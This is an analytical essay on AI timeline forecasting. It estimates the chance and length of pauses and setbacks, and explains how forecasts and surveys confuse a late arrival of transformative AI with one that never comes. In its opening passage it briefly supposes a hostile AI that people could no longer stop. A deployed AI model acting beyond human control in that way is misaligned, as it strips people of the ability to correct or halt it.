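The first input is the chance that all the leading states agree to halt or sharply slow frontier AI before transformative AI arrives. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States approached China today. He gives 40% for such an agreement sometime before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop a hostile AI. The 40% is too high to use here because he thinks the point of no return may come ten years or more after AGI, so many of these agreements could come after transformative AI.

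Suppose that the chance of an agreement is 0.5% a year until 2029 and 1–3% a year afterward. If transformative AI arrives at a rate of 8% a year, the agreement comes first in 10–24% of cases. At a rate of 15%, it comes first in 5–13%. A working range of 5–25% seems reasonable. The yearly chance of an agreement probably changes over time, because Alexander sees an even chance that, before the point of no return, an AI disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks did. An agreement is therefore most likely when AI is already powerful, which may be just before or just after transformative AI arrives.

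The second input is the length of the delay. These weights are rough judgments.

| Kind of agreement | Share of cases | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A pause that expires or collapses within a few years | 65% | 1 year |
| A slowdown that governments keep extending | 25% | 6 years |
| A broad ban that covers research and chips | 10% | 25 years |

If there is an agreement, the average delay is about 4.7 years, though the typical delay is one year. Multiplying the average by the chance of an agreement makes the mean arrival date 3 to 14 months later. The chance of a delay lasting decades is 0.5–2.5%.

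The third input is the share of agreements that are permanent. Short pauses and slowdowns should almost never be permanent. Some broad bans might become entrenched, with a chance of repeal that shrinks as fast as in the 37% example. If 5–25% of broad bans become entrenched in this way, 2–9% of all broad bans are permanent, or 0.2–0.9% of all agreements. The resulting probability that transformative AI never arrives is at most about 0.2%.

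Something else could end civilization during a long ban, and that risk has to be counted separately. Alexander guesses, with numbers he calls fake, that a 30-year pause would carry a 5% chance of self-destruction from each of biological weapons, nuclear war and social decline. At that rate, the extra 25 years under a broad ban would carry a risk of about 13%, which is higher than the chance that the ban is permanent.

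## How forecasts confuse late with never

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who both worked on AI in industry, gave transformative AI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 41% chance of arriving by 2100. The arithmetic in their essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, is unusually explicit, which makes it a good example of how a delay can look like permanent prevention. Their definition of transformative AI is slightly stricter than this report's, because it also requires cheap robots and large-scale deployment.

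### One list of dangers, two deadlines

Both estimates come from multiplying the probabilities of completing each technical step, from inventing the algorithms to building enough chips, and of avoiding each of five kinds of derailment. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All the technical steps succeed | 1.1% | 57% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
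| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| Everything together | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%. They would have put it lower (perhaps 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war), but they thought that a country about to build cheap AGI would give its rivals a reason to attack. They estimate a 75% chance that a severe war would delay transformative AI past the deadline, so the overall chance of derailment by war is 30%. They also assume one depression every 200 years, or about a 10% chance over 20 years, and guess that half of such depressions would delay transformative AI past the deadline, which gives a 5% chance of derailment.

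The essay's estimate of derailment by war falls from 30% for 2043 to 10% for 2100, and its estimate of derailment by depression falls from 5% to 2%, even though the extra 57 years leave more time for wars. The essay explains that a war or depression could stop the work for decades and transformative AI could still arrive before 2100. Over that longer period, a setback matters only if it causes a "durable inability to produce, or lack of interest in," the technology. By these estimates, most of the 30% is the chance that war delays transformative AI past 2043 but not past 2100.

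Much of it may be minor delay. They expected that transformative AI, if it came by 2043, would probably come near the end of the period. A war that delayed it from 2041 to 2044 would then count as a derailment, just as a war that prevented it forever would. They advise anyone who expects transformative AI within five or ten years to cut the derailment figures substantially. The 75% therefore reflects how close to the deadline they expected it to arrive at least as much as how long they expected a war to delay it.

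### What is left in 2100

The remaining 10% and 2% also depend on a deadline, 2100, so they include wars and depressions that delay transformative AI past that year without preventing it permanently. A war in 2095 that caused a ten-year delay would count, and so would a war in 2040 that caused a 70-year delay.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the 10% is delay rather than permanent prevention. If severe wars keep coming at the rate that gives 40% in 20 years, there is about an 86% chance of at least one by 2100. For the chance of derailment to be 10%, about one in nine futures with a severe war must miss the deadline because of it. The earlier estimate of the chance that a war over Taiwan would permanently prevent advanced AI was below 1%, as long as nobody used nuclear weapons. Nuclear war could explain some of the difference, since the forecast includes a 10% chance of one between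 great powers within 20 years. But most people would survive even that, so it would usually cause only a delay.

The gap is similar for depressions. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one depression between 2023 and 2100 is 32%. A 2% chance of derailment therefore means that about one depression in 16 keeps transformative AI from arriving this century. That is not absurd if the depression comes late in the century, but it would be more than ten times too high as an estimate of how often a depression would end the effort permanently.

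The five kinds of setback account for only 16 percentage points of the 59% probability that advanced AI won't arrive by 2100. The other 43 points come from doubts about algorithms, costs and robots, which now look too pessimistic after three years of rapid progress. Some of those 43 points also represent delay, since a problem still unsolved in 2100 could be solved by 2120.

### The dispute over conditional probabilities

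Critics of the essay mostly objected to how it multiplied its figures. Each figure is supposed to assume that the earlier steps succeed, and one of those steps is an enormous expansion of chip production. If that many chip factories had been built, a much smaller share would be in Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they might have relied too heavily on where chips are made today. The same problem applies to heavy regulation, which would slow the technical work. If that work succeeds on time, there is probably less regulation.

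A subtler objection is that a 62% combined chance for the five derailments seems too high for the time available. If the technical steps have a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in the rare cases when they are, they will probably be finished just before the deadline, leaving very little time for anything to derail the result.

The reply was that the derailments are setbacks along the way, not events that come afterward. The 1% is a baseline forecast of the chance that the steps would be complete by 2043 if nothing interrupted them. This structure is sensible, but it changes what the later figures should measure. A setback can cause a missed deadline only if the deadline would otherwise have been met, so its effect depends on how much time there was to spare, which a single probability such as 75% doesn't show.

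Critics pointed out that every factor lowers the estimate. A forecaster who lists events that could delay AI should also list events that could speed it up. Suppose an arms race, an investment boom and an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs each have a 1% chance of bringing transformative AI forward to 2043. The estimate then rises from 0.4% to about 3%, or to about 14% if each has a 5% chance.

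### Reading "not by 2043" as never

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give transformative AI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043, but they give it about a 41% chance of arriving between 2044 and 2100, and they say plainly that they consider AGI possible and likely. A reader who stops at their paper's title might well conclude that transformative AI will almost certainly never arrive.

People can easily confuse late with never because they use the answer to a deadline question for other purposes, such as judging whether a slow project will ever be useful.

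Adding a second, later deadline helps a great deal in telling late from never. Ana and Ben, the two imaginary forecasters from the start, both give an 80% chance by 2060, but Ana's rises to 97% by 2100, while Ben's stays at 80%. This makes the 2100 column the most informative part of the 2023 essay, even though it was added mainly to show that the essay's method could produce a high number.

### Surveys with one remainder

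Most surveys cover only the years up to some cutoff, so the remaining probability combines late arrival with no arrival at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the other 20% covers both AGI that arrives in 2100 or later and AGI that never arrives.

The panel's dates give a weak hint about how that 20% divides between late and never. Combining them with the 80% leaves about 40% with no AGI by 2065 and 20% with none by 2100. The remainder halves over those 35 years, which is an arrival rate of about 2% a year. If that rate continued after 2100, the 20% would shrink to about 3% by 2200 and eventually to nothing. The answers are therefore equally consistent with a panel that thinks AGI is certain to arrive eventually and one that thinks the chances run out around 2100.

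The AGI question is about what panelists will agree on, which adds a further complication. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes an earlier question to the same panel, which asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress. That percentage is not the probability of rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and would be obvious to everybody if it happened, expects the share to be either 100% or zero. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings. The AGI question avoids this particular mistake because it asks for a probability.

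Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and treat an event that may never happen as one that will happen late. The large surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace ask each person for a few estimates, such as the chance of human-level AI within a given number of years. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that always approaches 100% eventually, to each person's answers. If a researcher answers 30%, 40% and 42% because she thinks the goal may be impossible, the fitted curve has an extremely long tail but leaves no probability for never. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey's median date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 in a year. Dates that far away depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and the 48-year shift shows how little the answers constrain them.

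Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. That shift is longer than most delays that a war or a depression would cause.

### Formats that have no place for never

Some forecasting questions allow only a date as an answer. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. That interval leaves 5% for everything after 2120. A forecaster who thought AI had a 15% chance of never arriving could have expressed this only by giving a very late year.

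The same tournament included a question with deadlines about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave about a 75% chance that he would by 2100, leaving 25% for later or never. The two questions concern different events, so some of the gap between the answers may be real. But if the events were the same, the answers would put about 20% on the two decades from 2100 to 2120, more than on any earlier pair of decades after 2060. Few forecasters would choose that distribution on purpose. It is more likely that the first question's format left less room for doubt than the second's.

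Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus only partly separate "late" from "never". Their date questions can have an open upper limit, which lets forecasters put probability beyond the last date. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each put 20% beyond the last date when the range ends in 2060. If the range ends in 2100 instead, Ana puts 3% beyond it and Ben still puts 20%. Ben's 20% could mean 2101 or never, and both get the same score if the event hasn't happened by the last date. A closed upper limit is worse because forecasters have to spread their probability of "never" over the available dates.

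### Long lists of dangers

People judge a danger more likely when someone describes it in more detail. For *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. One group gave an average chance of 58% that a death was due to natural causes. Another group estimated the same category in three parts (heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes), and their averages added up to 73%.

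A list of setbacks can raise a forecaster's estimate even though she has learned nothing new about the world. She might give a 3% chance that something will permanently prevent transformative AI. If she then sees a list of ten separate dangers, from cyberwar to a religious revival, she may feel that each deserves at least 2%. If the dangers are independent, the combined chance is at least 18%.

Listing examples doesn't always raise an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unusual examples can lower it. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from disease, presumably because the list made them think of weak cases. But a war over Taiwan and a repeat of the 1930s are not weak cases, so overestimation seems the bigger worry for a list that includes them.

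People also underestimate causes that are left off a list. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then removed three branches, including the starter and the ignition, to which people had assigned 39%. The share for "all other problems" should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but they also fell well short.

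A forecaster who works from a long list of setbacks will probably overestimate them, while one who models only chips, researchers and algorithms will probably underestimate them. A reasonable precaution is to estimate the total before looking at any list, then estimate the parts, and look for the reason if the two estimates differ.

### Forgetting how long the period is

Many people barely raise their probability estimate when an event has more time to happen. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who asked forecasters whether Syria's Assad regime would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave a 40% chance within three months and 41% within six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. If the risk is constant over time, 40% in three months implies 64% in six, and 15% implies 28%, so only the superforecasters were close to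 consistent.

Forecasters can assign probability to "never" by accident. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 70% chance by 2060 and, asked on another day, a 73% chance by 2100. Those answers imply that if it hasn't arrived by 2060, its chance of arriving is less than 0.3% a year for the next 40 years, as if work on it had almost stopped. The forecaster may believe that, but more likely had a general impression of "probably, but I'm not sure" and gave it both times. Converting the answers into a yearly rate and asking whether the forecaster can defend it is an easy check that would catch most cases.

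The same habit can lead people to underestimate the risk of a setback. Someone who thinks "there's a 10% chance of war over Taiwan" without a period in mind may use 10% for both the next five years and the next 20.

### Forecasts that leave setbacks out

Some forecasts don't make clear whether their dates allow for political slowdowns. The AI Futures Project now gives dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group had not been very clear about this before. Its supplementary materials implied that it was adjusting for political slowdowns, but its members hadn't thought much about the matter, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. The group's earlier forecasts therefore can't be safely compared even with one another.

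The group thinks the conditional forecast is more informative than one that tries to account for various levels of slowdown. That seems right, because the group's expertise is in modeling AI research, and its guess about Chinese policy toward Taiwan would add noise to an otherwise clear result.

But readers have to remember the condition, and the late part of the forecast makes it easy to forget. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed the long right tail of one of its forecasts to the shape of the distribution and to slower growth in compute and human labor in later years. Those are reasons the work might be slow, so delays from interruptions such as wars and slumps would have to be added, even though readers could easily assume the tail already allows for them.

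Baram Sosis complained in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* that forecasters rarely mention outside shocks, let alone give a probability for them. He thought the omission was fairly harmless when many people expected AI to take off in 2027, because a war unrelated to AI was unlikely to come first. It became harder to excuse as some forecasters' dates moved into the 2030s. In one scenario he cites, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and does so only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The August update states the assumption clearly but doesn't give the probability of a setback.

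Accounting for setbacks can noticeably change a forecast. Brendan Halstead gives an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. If a war, a slump or a treaty would delay it past that date in a tenth of those cases, the chance falls to 72%, and the chance of no automated coder by then rises from 20% to 28%.

Leaving setbacks out of a forecast causes the largest proportional error for people who expect AI soon. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a setback that would push any arrival past 2050. A forecaster whose baseline leaves 20% for after 2050 should raise that to 28%. One whose baseline leaves only 5% should raise it to 14.5%. About two-thirds of that 14.5% comes from the setback, so it depends mostly on politics and war.

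A slowdown could come from a policy that the group itself wants. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's July plan for a verified slowdown agreed by the United States, China and other powers. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The group can consistently forecast what will happen without a policy and campaign for that policy. But anyone who reads the forecast as a prediction of the actual date is assuming that the campaign will fail.

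### Adding the delays back

In 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett published timelines for transformative AI with and without delays. Assuming no substantial delays and no disasters such as a major war, he thought it would probably arrive within about 15 years. When he allowed for delays, especially regulation, and for errors in his model, his median was 20 to 30 years away, with a tail extending many decades further. He moved probability to later dates instead of counting it as never, which is the right treatment for a setback that will probably end. Because he gave both figures, readers could also see roughly how much of the wait he attributed to delays and model error.

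His median moved a long way, partly because he considered substantial regulation likely.

Barnett's low probability for early arrival was harder to defend. His published curve gave transformative AI only a 2% chance of arriving before 2030, while a well-known model that ignored delays gave about 28%. A critic argued that the chance of no significant delay was at least 20%, which would make the chance of arrival before 2030 at least about 6%. Barnett agreed that he should probably have given 3–6%.

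The critic's point applies to any forecast that includes setbacks. Moving the whole forecast later by the average delay is wrong because in many cases there is no delay. In the worked example, the average delay is 5 years. Adding that to every case would put the median at 13.7 years and the 90th percentile at 33.8, when the correct figures are 9.8 and 45.4. It would also rule out arrival in the first five years, which has a 31% chance. A forecaster should work out the cases with and without a setback separately, then combine them.

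Barnett also had trouble drawing the curve because Metaculus's sliders couldn't produce a very low chance before 2027 followed by a rapid rise. After he changed it to a different compromise, the curve showed an 18% chance before 2030, though he said his underlying view had changed only a little.

### Why scoring seldom corrects the mistake

The worked example shows why forecasters who confuse late with never would take a long time to do badly and learn from it. In the example, transformative AI arrives at a rate of 8% a year from 2027, and a setback that strikes at a rate of 2% a year prevents it from arriving for 25 years. One forecaster correctly treats the setback as a delay, while another thinks it would prevent transformative AI permanently. The table shows the chance each forecaster gives that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

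| At the start of | Setback treated as a delay | Setback treated as never |
|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 49% | 49% |
| 2052 | 27% | 27% |
| 2060 | 20% | 23% |
| 2080 | 6% | 20% |
| 2100 | 1.5% | 20% |

The two forecasts are identical for 25 years because no halt can end before 2052. In 73% of cases, transformative AI arrives before then, so both forecasters get the same score and nobody finds out that one of them was wrong.

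Even a question about 2060 would barely show which of the two forecasters is right. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). If one forecast gives the true probability, its average advantage over the other is the square of the difference between them, which is about 0.001 for 2060. For 2100 the average advantage is about 0.034, but both forecasters will probably have died by then.

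The correct forecast gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving between 2052 and 2100, and the mistaken one gives it 6.5%. If it arrives in that period, the result will favor the correct forecast by nearly four to one, which is good evidence but comes from a single event. If it still hasn't arrived by 2100, the mistaken forecast will look much better, because it gave that outcome a 20% chance and the correct one gave it 1.5%.

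Short-term predictions don't help much in judging long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so researchers can't use them to check anyone's calibration and score short-term predictions instead. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But a person can expect a late date because she expects a war, even if she doesn't expect slow progress on benchmarks. Even perfect benchmark forecasts wouldn't show whether she is right about the war or what follows it.

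The 2022 tournament tried another solution for its long-run questions, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages effort and discourages eccentric answers, but it can't correct a confusion that everybody shares, because a forecaster who recognized the confusion would lose points for disagreeing.

Questions about recovery over shorter periods would be more useful. If a blockade cut off Taiwan's chips, forecasters could estimate how likely world production of AI chips was to regain its old level within seven years. Those who thought the setback was permanent would presumably give a low figure, and they could check their forecasts within seven years instead of seventy.

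### Questions that separate the two

The simplest way to improve an existing survey is to add the question "If transformative AI has not arrived by 2100, what is the chance that it arrives later?" Ana would answer 100% and Ben would answer zero. The expert panel's answer would divide most of its remaining 20%, which nobody can currently interpret, between "later" and "never".

To find out what forecasters think about a particular setback, a survey needs four questions. For Taiwan they might be:

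1. What is the chance that a war or blockade stops most of Taiwan's chip exports before transformative AI arrives?
2. If that doesn't happen first, when will transformative AI arrive?
3. If it does happen first, and transformative AI still arrives eventually, how many years after the start of the war will that be?
4. If it does happen first, what is the chance that transformative AI never arrives, and what would stop people from resuming the work?

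The first question gives the chance of a setback, the second gives the baseline forecast, and the fourth gives the permanent share. The length of the delay comes from comparing the third answer with the wait the forecaster would have expected at the same date without a war. The second and third questions should ask for several percentiles, including the 90th, because most of a setback's effect is in the tail.

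Forecasters already answer questions like these on other subjects. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 39% chance that the United States would put more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July 2026. If that happened, the group expected hostilities to end around August 12, 2026, with an 80% interval running to June 2030. Otherwise, it expected them to end around May 30, with an interval running only to September 2027. Assuming a deployment made the central date about 11 weeks later and the end of the interval nearly three years later. A single forecast that blended the two cases would have hidden most of that difference.

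Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials can compare policies when they hear how the date of an event changes under each one. Hearing only that the event has a 20% chance gives them little help in deciding what to do.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer well, because the right figure is probably small and people are bad at estimating small percentages. In 2023, researchers asked the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds of one in some number. A survey should therefore offer odds such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the permanent share. It should also require forecasters to give a reason, since someone who can't name anything that would permanently block a restart probably means a very long delay rather than never.
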